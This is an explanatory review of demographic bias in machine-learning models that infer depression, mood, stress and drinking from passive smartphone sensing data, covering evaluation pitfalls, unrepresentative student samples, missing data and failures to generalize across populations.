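# Demographic bias in models that infer mental health and behaviour from smartphone data

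## How phone data is turned into a guess about mood, stress or drinking

Smartphones record their location, movement, unlocks and app use. Passive sensing is the collection of such data from a phone's sensors and logs without the user having to do anything. For more than a decade, researchers have trained models on this data to infer depression, mood, stress or drinking. The models learn from self-report labels, which are participants' own answers about their mood, symptoms or drinking. In this field, demographic bias means that a model's errors fall more heavily on some subgroups than on others. A subgroup is the participants who share an attribute such as age band, gender, ethnicity, income band or country. Such bias is a concern because most of the training data comes from young adults, often students, in a few countries. Most experiments testing the models on other people date from 2021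 to 2024.

Developers want to use these models for screening, for monitoring patients between appointments, and for sending prompts at useful moments, as in *PULSE* (2026), a system for cancer survivors. A missed case leaves someone without help, while a false alarm causes worry and takes a clinician's time from someone else. The two errors can affect different groups. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* that underrating the risk of depressed men could further discourage men, who already seek care less often, and that overrating the risk of healthy people on low incomes draws resources away from others who need them.

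### One participant, two weeks of data

Adler and colleagues analysed data from a study that followed adults across the United States between 2019 and 2021. For participants with Android phones, the study's app recorded their location every five minutes and the time of every screen unlock for 16 weeks. Every third week, it also asked them several times to fill in the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and researchers commonly treat 10 or more as clinically significant depression. Adler and colleagues averaged each participant's scores within each of those weeks and classified the average as either below 10 or at least 10.

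Two weeks of location data come to about four thousand points on a map. These are of little use to a model as they stand, so researchers first turn them into features, numbers that summarise behaviour over a day or a fortnight. Many of the standard ones come from *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The software in that study treated any reading under 1 km/h as standing still, then grouped the stationary readings into places with a radius of at most 500 metres. It identified home as the place, among the three most visited, where the phone spent most time between midnight and 6 a.m. Time at home is one feature. Another is entropy, which measures the variety of places visited and is computed as −∑ p log p, where p is the share of time spent at each place. Someone who spends 80% of the time at home and 20%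 at work has an entropy of about 0.50, while an even split between the two gives 0.69. A third feature, circadian movement, measures how closely a person's travel follows a 24-hour rhythm.

Adler and colleagues reduced each participant's fortnight of locations to seven numbers. For phone use, they counted unlocks and minutes of use for each day and each six-hour block of the day, then took the average and spread over the 14 days. They estimated sleep from the gaps between unlocks. Other studies collect more, such as *PocketPPD* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which screened new mothers in Japan for postpartum depression with an app that logged location every three minutes, accelerometer readings five times a second, calls, steps and screen events. *Smartphone Sensing for the Well-being of Young Adults* (Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez, 2020) separates embedded sensors, such as GPS and the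 accelerometer, from "interaction sensing", the record of app use, calls, messages and typing. The distinction matters for bias because how people use a phone varies a good deal with age.

Researchers then train a model to map features to a risk between 0 and 1. Each participant contributes several rows of data, one per reporting week, and each row contains the features and the label. Adler and colleagues' best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. To study mood, stress or drinking, researchers replace the questionnaire with a mood rating or a report of last night's drinks, and the rest of the procedure is nearly the same.

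Phone location data is only weakly related to depression, even when people are not split into subgroups. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. Distance travelled had the strongest link with depression, a correlation of −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between people's scores. Time at home had a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1%. The 2015 study had found correlations near −0.6 for some location features, but only 18 of its 40 recruits had enough location data to be included. Terhorst and colleagues also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so even the pooled correlations may overstate the link.

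A newer approach needs no training on labelled examples from other people. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a person's daily feature values from two periods at least 50 days apart, plus their questionnaire answers from the earlier period, and had the models judge whether symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened. The system matched or beat models trained on additional labelled data. However, its prompts include statements from published research about how sleep, activity, movement and phone use relate to depression and anxiety, so peculiarities of the participants in that research can still influence its judgements.

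### Scoring the guesses

These models are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a model might give a risk of 0.9 to a young person with depression, 0.6 to a healthy young person, 0.5 to an older person with depression, and 0.2 to a healthy older person. Pairing each depressed person with each healthy one makes four pairs. The model ranks three of them correctly but puts the depressed older person (0.5) below the healthy young person (0.6), so its AUC is three out of four, or 0.75.

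Within each age group, though, the ranking is perfect. All of the error comes from comparing across ages, because the model scores young people higher whether or not they are depressed. Researchers call this tendency ranking bias, and it would not show up in an AUC computed separately for each subgroup. If a clinic followed up everyone with a risk above 0.55, it would call in the healthy young person and overlook the depressed older one.

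### New people and new days

An AUC also depends on which people the model is tested on. Adler and colleagues split their 650 participants into five parts, trained on four (520 people), predicted for the remaining 130, and rotated the parts until every participant had a prediction from a model trained without their data. A model tested only on people whose data it wasn't trained on is a population-level model. Researchers can instead shuffle all the rows together, so that some of a participant's weeks are used for training and others for testing.

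*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy example to show how a model can score too well when the same person's recordings appear in both its training and test data. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here because the slower healthy person's speed falls between those of the two patients, and a model tested on someone outside its training data is right about half the time. Shuffling ten recordings of each person between training and test data raises the same model's score to 100%, because the model can match a speed of 0.4 to the second healthy person, whose diagnosis is in the training data. The same thing happens with real sensors. In phone recordings of 30 people doing six everyday activities, shuffling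 gave an error of about 2% regardless of the number of participants, while testing on new people gave 27% with two participants and 7 to 9% with all 30.

Phone data makes it easy for a model to recognise individual people, and *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019) describes sensor streams as digital fingerprints. Of 62 papers that Saeb and colleagues reviewed in 2017, 28 had shuffled rows, which can put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Their median error was 5.6%, against 13% for papers that held out whole people. Even when data is split by person, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* cautions that developers who keep adjusting a model after looking at its test results are slowly fitting it to the test. Testing on a separate dataset is a cleaner check,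 but *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found it in only one of 42 studies of phones and wearables.

Testing on new days of the same people is legitimate when a clinic would use the model that way, for instance to follow a patient who has already answered some questionnaires. A partially personalised model, which some papers call a hybrid model, is trained partly on data from the people it is tested on. Researchers have tried this for students' moods in eight countries. Such a model should be compared with a baseline that repeats each person's earlier score. Adler and colleagues built a personalised version of their depression model that reached an AUC of 0.68, while repeating each person's first PHQ-8 score for every later week scored above 0.80. Depression scores change slowly, so a model can look accurate on new days while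 adding nothing to what the person reported at the start.

### Five ways to fail a subgroup

A model may do badly on a group simply because too few of its members were in the training data. Fitting a model means reducing the total error over all the rows, so a group with few rows has little effect on the result. Shen and colleagues found a median of about 60 participants per study. A group that makes up a tenth of a study that size has six people, and under fivefold testing the model trains on about five of them. Six people are also too few to show reliably whether the model works for the group. Recruiting more members helps if each feature is associated with the outcome in the same direction for them as for everyone else.

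A feature can mean different things for different groups. Staying in is a textbook sign of depressive withdrawal, but Tang and colleagues note that a mother may stay in to look after a newborn. Differences can also arise earlier, when the software computes the feature. The 2015 method of finding someone's home assumes that people sleep there at night, which was safe in a sample without night-shift workers. It would identify the hospital as a night nurse's home, so "time at home" would measure time at work. Adler and colleagues looked for features whose link with depression reverses between groups and reported several, including one that reverses between low-income and middle-income Americans.

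A feature can also mean the same thing in two groups but have a different usual level in each. Younger people use their phones more than older people. If heavy use goes with depression at every age, a model that knows only the amount of use will still score healthy young people as more likely to be depressed than depressed older people, as with the four invented people above. Usual levels also differ between individuals. *PULSE* gives the example of 500 steps, which may be a bad day for one person and an ordinary one for another. Higher scores for a group are not wrong in themselves, since depression may be more common there, but they become a problem when the group's healthy members score higher than depressed members of other groups.

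The natural way to correct for a difference in level is to compare people with themselves. *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* (2024) plots one participant's weekly variety of places against that person's own average, and the weeks with worse symptoms tended to fall below it. But there is little evidence for doing this at scale. Terhorst and colleagues distinguish whether people who stay home more are more depressed than others from whether a given person is more depressed in weeks when they stay home more. Only three of their studies addressed the second question, and the results were too mixed to pool. Comparing people with themselves would also not help the mother with the newborn, whose movement drops below her own average for reasons unrelated to depression.

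The questionnaire answers used as labels can also be biased. Two equally depressed people may answer the same question differently because one grew up somewhere that depression appears more as tiredness than sadness. A model trained on those answers also learns this difference in answering. Testing cannot reveal the problem because it uses the same answers, so a model that reproduced a skewed questionnaire exactly would get a perfect score.

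Evidence suggests that the most widely used depression questionnaires mostly work the same way across demographic groups. In *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017) examined the nine-question version, which adds an item on suicidal thoughts, among 23,182 people from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. Its questions related to depression in the same way in all six groups, even under the strictest of four successive tests. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found similar results across age, sex and income groups in Peru, as did *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9* (2025) across 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries. The Peruvian paper also notes an exception among people at high risk of depression, for whom a screening model most needs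 to be accurate. Among high-risk primary care patients in the Netherlands, disturbed sleep weighed more heavily in women's scores and loss of interest in men's.

Other labels look less reliable. *Differential item functioning of the Geriatric Depression Scale‐short form* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 questions on a depression scale for older adults worked differently depending on who was answering, with cognitive impairment the strongest influence. Drinking labels may be even less reliable. *Childhood exposure to danger increases Black youths' alcohol consumption* (2025) compared what a sample of Black Americans said about their drinking with biological measures of it. Participants' reports at 19 to 23 matched the biological measures in young adulthood, but their reports at 29 did not, apparently because many were underreporting by then. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that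 one ethnic group reports less honestly than another, but it does show that the accuracy of a drinking label can change with age. The students' answers used to train a model may therefore not be comparable with answers given a decade later.

Some phone data is never collected because batteries run out, owners switch off GPS, or operating systems cut background apps to save power. Kiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping*, measured these gaps among 211 people in six American studies. At the start of a study, about 19% of the expected accelerometer data and 27% of the GPS data was missing. Black participants had a 64% higher rate of missing accelerometer data than white participants, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6% to about 150%. A dozen of the Black participants came from a single study of nurses,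 so habits at work may explain part of the difference. The researchers found no difference in missing GPS data by gender, ethnicity, education or age. iPhone owners had about a third less missing GPS data than Android owners, and which phone people own is related to income. Four of the six studies recruited only Harvard undergraduates, so the absence of other differences is hard to generalise.

The harm from gaps in the data comes from how researchers handle them. Some researchers drop the people who have gaps. The 2015 study lost 12 of its 40 participants this way, and Adler and colleagues removed 288 of their 938 participants for not answering a questionnaire in every reporting week. Others fill the gaps with estimates based on the rest of the data, which makes the people with the most gaps look more like everyone else. Readers can seldom judge how much this matters, because only six of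 the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed reported how much data was missing.

### When the overall figure hides the failure

A feature with opposite meanings in different groups is the hardest of these problems to spot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a study has 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, and half of each group is depressed. In group A, 70% of the depressed people and 30% of the healthy people have low mobility. In group B, these percentages are reversed. The model classifies people with low mobility in either group as depressed.

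| | Depressed people with low mobility | Healthy people with low mobility | People the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (800) | 280 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 560 (70%) |
| Group B (200) | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 60 (30%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 310 of 500 | 190 of 500 | 620 (62%) |

A paper that reported only the bottom row would have a modest, believable result, even though the rule is worse than a coin toss for group B. Person-wise testing would not expose this, because new people drawn from the same mix would also be four-fifths group A, and the rule would still be right for about 62% of them. A more lopsided sample, with 950 people in A and 50 in B, would raise the overall figure to 68%.

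Recruiting equal numbers from each group makes the problem visible in the overall accuracy but does not fix it for anyone. With 500 people in each group, the low-mobility people in group A are 175 depressed and 75 healthy, and those in group B are 75 depressed and 175 healthy. Across both groups, 250 low-mobility people are depressed and 250 are healthy, and the same is true of the high-mobility people. Mobility therefore carries no information about depression in the sample as a whole. The old rule and its opposite are each right for exactly half of the participants, and no other rule based on mobility alone can do better. If the model ends up guessing, group A loses its 70% accuracy.

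A model that also received each person's group could apply opposite rules to the two groups and be right for 70% of the people in each. This only works if someone already knows which groups to separate. Adler and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding demographic information did not improve such models' predictions, and conclude that researchers need ways to define subgroups that go beyond demographics.

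## Who took part in 26 studies of young adults

Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez screened more than 400 articles and kept 26 phone-sensing studies of health and well-being from 2010 to 2020. For each study they recorded the sample diversity, meaning the participants' age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and country. They also recorded the target audience, meaning the intended users, as either young adults (roughly ages 18 to 35) or "All".

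The review included only studies with young adults among the participants, so it can't show how much of the field relies on young people. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression* (Choi, Ooi and Lottridge, 2024) gives a better indication. It covers 40 studies of adults without severe mental illness, with no upper age limit, and 28 of them had recruited university students.

### Where the participants came from

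Sixteen of the 26 studies took place only in the United States. Three took place in Switzerland, two in Britain, two in China and one in Turkey. One split its participants between China and the United States, and one collected data worldwide. A study's country is only a rough guide to where its participants came from, since two of the American studies recruited graduate students from 16 countries. Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez found only one study that used geographic differences in its analysis, a Swiss study of drinking that compared two cities.

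Twenty of the 26 studies recruited all or most of their participants at universities.

| Published | Studies | Aimed at all | Aimed at young adults | Recruited mainly at universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2014–2020 | 18 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The audience columns add up to 25, not 26, because the review leaves the audience blank for a 2020 study of students in Turkey. The review's table has some small errors. For example, it lists 35 men and 11 women for another 2020 study that had 105 students, which is the split in the row above. None of the visible errors would change these counts.

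After 2013, the target audience changed from nearly always "All" to mostly young adults. Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez note that most of the studies up to 2013 named no specific audience, so "All" probably includes some studies whose researchers never considered the question. Recruitment hardly changed, with universities supplying most of the participants in six of the eight early studies and 14 of the 18 later ones. Researchers seem to have become more careful in describing the people they were already studying.

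The studies also began to disclose more about their participants. The 2010 study of EmotionSense, a system for recognising emotions, had 18 participants, and the review records only that they were members of a computer science department in Britain. Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez wrote to the original researchers when details were unclear, so gaps like this one may be hard to fill now. Later entries often give ages and the numbers of men and women. The review gives ethnicity for only five studies, all American and from 2014 or later, and income for none.

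Most of the samples were small. Half of the studies had 38 participants or fewer, and the worldwide study, with 18,000, had more than ten times as many as the other 25 combined. The 2025 review by Shen and colleagues suggests that little has changed. Of its 42 studies, 32 had fewer than 100 participants and 19 collected data for a week or less. The two reviews aren't quite comparable, because Shen and colleagues looked at people with diagnosed disorders and included wearables. Their patients are more like the people a clinic would want to monitor than students are.

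### One programming class

*StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study in the review. In spring 2013, it recruited students from a smartphone programming class at Dartmouth College, a small, selective American college. Of the 75 students in the class, 60 joined. The researchers removed the data of seven who later left the study and five who dropped the class. Of the remaining 48 students, 38 were men and 10 were women. Twenty-three were white, 23 Asian and two Black, and 30 were undergraduates and 18 graduate students. For ten weeks an app on their phones recorded activity, sleep, conversation and location, and asked them several questions a day about stress and mood.

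StudentLife is typical of the 26 studies in size, country and reliance on one university. Its share of men is less typical, as several of the other student studies had more women. It also describes its participants better than most, which is partly why its limits are easy to see. For example, any figure for its Black participants would be based on only two people.

Some of its features also depend on the campus. The researchers used Wi-Fi signals and a complete map of the college's access points to measure movement inside buildings. They used students' locations to work out who was in a lecture, and discarded the conversations the phones detected there. Stress rose over the term as the workload increased, and the app asked about stress more often near deadlines. A warehouse shift worker has no equivalent of a ten-week term, and the researchers would have no Wi-Fi map of the warehouse.

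Twelve people left the study, including five who dropped the class. Those five may have dropped it because they were struggling, which is the kind of strain the study set out to measure, but Wang and colleagues don't report their reasons. If so, the data underrepresents the students a support service would most want to find.

Researchers have kept using this data because it is public. *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (November 2026) still analyses the 2013 class. Dartmouth has since followed other students, including the 215 first-years whose data from 2017 to 2022 appears in *Unlocking Mental Health* (2025). Women made up 68% of that group and 21% of the 2013 class, so even "Dartmouth students" is too broad a description of the earlier sample.

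Descriptions of a sample also become less precise as they spread. The project's website at Dartmouth College now calls the 48 participants undergraduates, although 18 of them weren't. NNED, a network concerned with disparities in behavioural health, circulated an announcement, *StudentLife* (2014), which suggested that the app could also serve the general population. For instance, it could monitor employees' mental health and improve their productivity, although no one had taken part in the study as an employee.

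### What "all" would require

Of the ten studies aimed at all users, six recruited mainly at universities. Their participants were the computer scientists who tested EmotionSense; graduate students and their spouses; students in mock or real job interviews; graduate students, doctors and medical researchers; 32 people, including 24 students; and 28 members of a British university. A seventh study mixed students and teachers with urban office workers in China. An eighth does not report occupations, but 15 of its 18 participants were men. Only the remaining two had clearly broader samples.

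With samples like these, the claim that a model works for all people is untested. Testing on held-out participants only estimates accuracy for other people from the same source. A depression model trained and tested only on data from 28 people at one university may work for a retired bus driver, but nobody has measured whether it does. Expecting the same accuracy means assuming that each feature has the same meaning and a similar usual level for him as for the people at the university.

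The label does less harm when the claim is about engineering. The EmotionSense paper also reports its software's speed and energy use, and those results should hold for anyone with the same phone, whether or not they work in a computer science department. An early prototype can also be for everyone in the sense that its makers hope everyone will use it one day. The label misleads when readers take that hope as a claim about how well the model infers someone's mood.

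Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez argue that young adults often become stressed or depressed for different reasons from older people, such as coursework rather than family or a long-held job. A researcher who limits the claim to young adults doesn't have to assume that this difference, or the one in phone use, is unimportant.

Claims about young adults are still broader than most of the samples support. Of the 15 studies aimed at young adults, 13 recruited at universities, and the other two are both about drinking. Many people between 18 and 35 are working, unemployed or newly married, and few of them live on a campus. Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez single out a 2016 study of social anxiety that recruited only from psychology classes but drew conclusions about university students in general. They doubt that even this generalization is fair, since stress may depend on which classes a student takes.

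Variety in a small sample doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty-seven people tested a well-being app called BeWell+. Going by the percentages in the review, about 15 were graduate students, nine were doctors or medical researchers, and two or three were from computer science. These groups probably keep quite different hours, but each has too few people for a model to learn the differences.

The two broader samples were also limited. MyBehavior, a 2015 app that suggested changes to diet and exercise, had only 16 users, aged from their twenties to over 50, and most had kept food or exercise diaries before. The 18,000 participants in the worldwide study of mood were mostly born between 1970 and 2000, and were in full-time work or at university.

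More recently, Google's help allowed Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025) to log the phone use of 10,099 adults from all 50 American states, for up to four weeks each, in *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*. Younger participants used social apps more and reported lower moods. People who used other kinds of app heavily also tended to report lower moods, and this link was stronger among women and younger participants. All the links were weak, and even with age and gender included, the models accounted for less than 5% of the variation in mood.

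Winbush and colleagues' results bear on the word "all", although they weren't testing a screening model. A model trained only on students would overestimate how much older people usually use social apps. It would probably also slightly overestimate the link between using other apps and low mood. These links are so weak that the model might not be much use for students either.

### People who never reach the analysis

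Studies exclude people in several rounds, and phone type is often the first criterion. Of the 40 studies that Choi and colleagues reviewed, 27 accepted both Android phones and iPhones, 11 accepted only Android and two only iPhones. Researchers prefer Android because it gives apps more access to data such as typing and app use, and lets them run more easily in the background. The worldwide study with 18,000 participants, the broadest sample in the earlier review, accepted only Android phones and so excluded everyone with an iPhone.

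*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed undergraduates at the University of Colorado Boulder for up to a year. The study enrolled 28 students but excluded all three Android users, because Android phones and iPhones store data differently and combining the two would have complicated the processing. It also excluded one student who had answered too few questions. Of the 24 who remained, 22 were white and none were Black, and 13 came from families with incomes above $100,000. The study defined "emerging adults" as people aged 18 to 25, but nobody in the final sample was over 21. The published table has inconsistent figures for sex, listing eight women as 66.7% of the sample and 16 men as 33.3%.

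A narrow sample doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, even for similar people. Phanord and colleagues studied 24 iPhone users of nearly the same age at the same university. They measured how much of the variation in daily mood and stress their models explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A general model scored between 0.14 and 0.38 when they shuffled each student's days between training and test data, but between −0.11 and 0.01 when they tested it on students left out of training. Twenty-four people may be too few to learn from, so the result doesn't show that mood is unpredictable.

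Wang and colleagues avoided the phone problem by lending Android phones to the StudentLife class. Only 11 of the 48 participants ran the app on their own phone. The other 37 used a loaned one, often alongside their own. Lending worked fairly well. The researchers collected 81% of the expected sensor data from people with loaned phones and 87% from the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the phones cost money, and *Bioryhthm project monitors students* (2013), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, put the funding at two grants of $10,000.

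Most large studies can't afford this and rely on the devices people already own. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, examined MyHeart Counts, an American study of heart health that collected data through Apple's health software. About 50,000 people took part, and roughly one in ten shared basic data such as step counts. There was only about one woman for every five men. The women also tended to have older and cheaper phones. Newer models can be better at recognising movement, so the women's step counts may be less accurate, which would add measurement bias to their underrepresentation.

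Many people who join these studies soon drop out. Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, pooled eight American app studies, including MyHeart Counts, with 109,914 participants in total. The median participant stayed for five and a half days. People over 60 made up about 6% of a typical study but stayed for a median of seven days, compared with two or three days for those under 50. Compared with the census, Black people were underrepresented by about nine percentage points and Hispanic people by about eight. Those who joined, along with Asian participants, were concentrated in the groups that used the apps least. Men and women stayed equally long.

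Those eight studies included only two on depression and mostly asked participants for active input, such as surveys and tasks. Passive sensing takes less effort, so fewer people may drop out. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* describes a study closer to the subject, in which 614 people with Android phones and Fitbits took part for up to two years. More than two-thirds were still engaged after 43 weeks. Nearly 45% of those who stopped answering surveys after eight weeks kept sharing Fitbit data, for an average of 42 weeks.

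The participants who provided sensor data without self-report labels weren't a random selection. The least engaged participants scored four points higher on the PHQ-8 than the most engaged and were about five years younger. A model trained on the surveys therefore has the fewest examples from the people with the worst symptoms. Pratap and colleagues found that people with the condition under study stayed longer than healthy participants. Both findings can be true if having a condition gives people a reason to join and stay, while severe symptoms make it harder to keep answering.

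Young people are thus more likely to join digital studies but also more likely to drop out. *Enrollment and Retention of Participants in Remote Digital Health Studies* describes younger, richer and healthier people as overrepresented in digital studies, while *Digital health interventions for all* lists youth among the predictors of dropout, along with less education, lower socioeconomic status and poorer health. Poorer and sicker people are both less likely to join and more likely to leave if they do.

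Data also go missing for participants who stay in a study. Kiang and colleagues, who found more missing accelerometer data among Black participants and more missing GPS data among Android users, also found that the amount of missing data grew over time. The share of GPS data missing rose each week by about 0.9% of the previous week's share. At that rate, it would grow from 27% to about 43% in a year. Missing data also varied more between people than between studies, and most of that variation was unrelated to the demographic groups they compared.

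Data-quality rules then exclude more data. Phanord and colleagues kept only days on which the student had answered the mood questions and the phone had recorded at least ten hours of data, with no gap of eight hours or more. They also discarded several months of data because of a server fault. This left 2,786 of 8,218 data points. Such rules are reasonable, since two hours of data give little information about someone's movements that day, but they favour people who keep their phone charged and carry it all day. A paper that reports only the number of participants doesn't show how unevenly they contributed data.

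### Why researchers keep recruiting students

Convenience explains much of the reliance on students, since most of these studies came from university laboratories. Students were also easier to retain. Wang and colleagues emailed StudentLife participants whose phones stopped sending data, and offered prizes to those who collected the most. Four-fifths of participants stayed for the full ten weeks, whereas studies in this field can lose more than half their participants within a week. Because students share deadlines, researchers can also see how their behaviour changes under a known pressure, which is much harder with a thousand strangers.

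There are better reasons than convenience to study young adults. Phanord and colleagues cite a depression rate of 17.2% among people aged 18 to 25, the highest of any age group. Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez cite a smartphone ownership rate of 96% among Americans aged 18 to 29. Heavy phone use also gives a model more data. The StudentLife team at Dartmouth College says demand for mental health support on campus far exceeds the supply of professionals, and a tool that identified students in difficulty could help a counselling service decide whom to contact first.

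A student sample suits that purpose, and adding pensioners would not help the service. The sample would still have to resemble the students the service looks after, including those with the other kind of phone and those who stopped answering questions in week three. The method would also have to work for each new intake. Of the 28 student studies that Choi and colleagues reviewed, only two, both from 2023, checked whether a method worked across different years, classes and institutions.

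## Depression models moved from student samples to larger and mixed ones

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied one modelling procedure to two groups of Americans. Among 57 students at a large north-eastern university, it identified those with at least mild depression from phone location with an AUC of 0.82. Among 5,262 app users from all fifty states, the AUC was 0.57, only a little better than chance. Demographics alone may not explain the gap, because the two groups also differed in other ways, and in later tests models also failed to generalize between groups of very similar students.

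### Location data from students and app users

Both groups used MindDoc, an Android app for tracking mood. It asks short questions up to three times a day, and 17 of them are about symptoms of depression. After two weeks, Müller and colleagues scored the answers using the rules of the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual. Anyone with at least two core symptoms (low mood, loss of interest, fatigue) and two others, such as poor sleep or guilt, counted as depressed.

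The app logged the phone's coordinates whenever it detected a change of location. The researchers used two weeks of these readings to compute 170 features covering how far people travelled, how they divided their time between places and how regular their days were. They added six more based on step counts. They trained three kinds of model on a random 80% of the people, tested the models on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The simplest, a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, did best in both groups.

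| Information given to the logistic regression | AUC, 57 students | AUC, 5,262 app users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic details | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the larger group, sign-up questions about age, gender and similar characteristics were slightly more informative than two weeks of GPS data. In the student group, adding information lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.72, which suggests that the model had too many features for the number of students. Each training set had about 46 students, and each test set about 11.

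The student figure of 0.82 is therefore less certain than its reported margin suggests. Müller and colleagues give a margin of 0.03 either way, but this reflects only variation between splits of the same 57 people, not how much the result might change with a different 57. If half of them were depressed, a standard formula gives a plausible range of roughly 0.71 to 0.93. That whole range is well above 0.57, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a 2024 review of student models, lists the 0.82 as the only result based on location data alone, but wrongly attributes it to a random forest instead of the logistic regression. The review rates the evidence in all its studies as very low quality.

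### Splitting the large sample

A model with a poor overall score could still work for most people and fail only a few groups. Müller and colleagues checked this by calculating a separate AUC for each subgroup, using the model trained on the whole large sample. They divided people by gender, age, education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and whether they lived in a city or the country, and then by pairs of these, such as women aged 16 to 25. They kept the nearly 200 groups that had at least 50 people.

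The correlation between group size and AUC was −0.003, which suggests that the model did not fail groups because they were rare in the training data. Ethnic and sexual minorities had no consistent disadvantage. Only rural groups repeatedly had some of the lowest scores, perhaps because rural people differ more from one another in how they travel.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Separate AUCs for each group can't reveal ranking bias, and an overall AUC of 0.57 is close to chance, so even a group the model works poorly for would miss out on little accuracy.

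Müller and colleagues then trained a separate model on each subgroup's data. They reasoned that the same distance might be a short trip for a young city dweller and a long one for a 78-year-old in the country, and that separate models could account for the difference. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52, lower than the single model's 0.57. Small groups had little training data, but models for the larger groups did no better. Grouping people by movement patterns instead of demographics didn't help either.

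In the invented example, where low mobility had opposite meanings in groups A and B, a model trained only on group A would have been right for 70% of that group. There was no comparable improvement here, so features whose meanings reverse between these demographic groups are unlikely to be the main reason for the low score.

Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university are alike in ways beyond their demographics. They follow the same calendar and rules, so a student who stops moving around campus stands out. People aged 26 to 35 in American cities have varied jobs and routines, so staying in is a less reliable sign of depression among them.

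### Other differences between the two groups

The large sample was more varied than the student one, but almost as young. About 89% of the app users were 35 or younger, compared with 93% of the students, so the study provides little evidence about older people. The groups differed more in gender and ethnicity. Women made up 69% of the app users and 46% of the students. Among the app users, 77% were white, while two-thirds of the students were of Asian descent.

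The app users had also downloaded a mood tracker of their own accord, while the researchers recruited the students and paid them $20. The app users took part between December 2018 and February 2020, and the students in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed American campuses. Depending on which weeks they took part, the students may have been attending lectures in person or in lockdown.

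The researchers dropped anyone with fewer than 1,000 location readings, which removed 37 of the 94 students who had finished the survey and 3,460 of the 9,562 app users in the United States. Because the app took a reading when people moved, this rule probably removed many people who rarely went out, including some of the most depressed. Setting the minimum higher didn't improve the predictions.

There were also 92 times as many app users as students, so chance could have affected the students' result more. Of the 19 studies of location and depression that Terhorst and colleagues pooled, 15 were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. One could test for a fluke by drawing many random groups of 57 from the 5,262 app users and counting how often a group reached 0.82.

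Müller and colleagues trained a new model for each sample and did not test the student model on the app users. They found that location predicted depression less well in the mixed sample, even with a model trained on that sample. A model trained on the 57 students would probably have done no better there.

### Similar students at another university or in another year

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM*, tested models on new datasets from similar participants. They recruited undergraduates at two American universities in the spring of 2018 and again in the spring of 2019, producing four datasets with 534 people in total. Each study lasted ten weeks, and all took place before the pandemic. The models had to identify students whose questionnaire answers indicated at least mild depressive symptoms.

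The researchers rebuilt nine published depression algorithms, some of them their own. They first trained and tested each algorithm on different students from the same dataset. Accuracy averaged 16 percentage points below the published figures for depression at the end of term, and 23 points below for weekly depression. Some of that shortfall may be because they left out call logs, Bluetooth and sound, which not all four datasets had.

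They then trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The best published algorithm had an AUC of 0.541. Eight techniques that other researchers had designed to help models handle unfamiliar data, mostly images and text, reached 0.523 at best. A new method called Reorder did best, at 0.575. It cuts each student's four weeks of data into ten blocks and shuffles them, and the model learns to restore the order while it learns to detect depression. This is meant to teach the model how one day's behaviour leads into the next, which may vary less between people than the behaviour itself.

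Three further tests separated some of the things that change when a model moves.

| Training and test data | What changed | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One university, then the other | University, app, students | 0.531 |
| One year, then the other | Year, most of the students | 0.542 |
| Same students, a year apart | Year | 0.616 |

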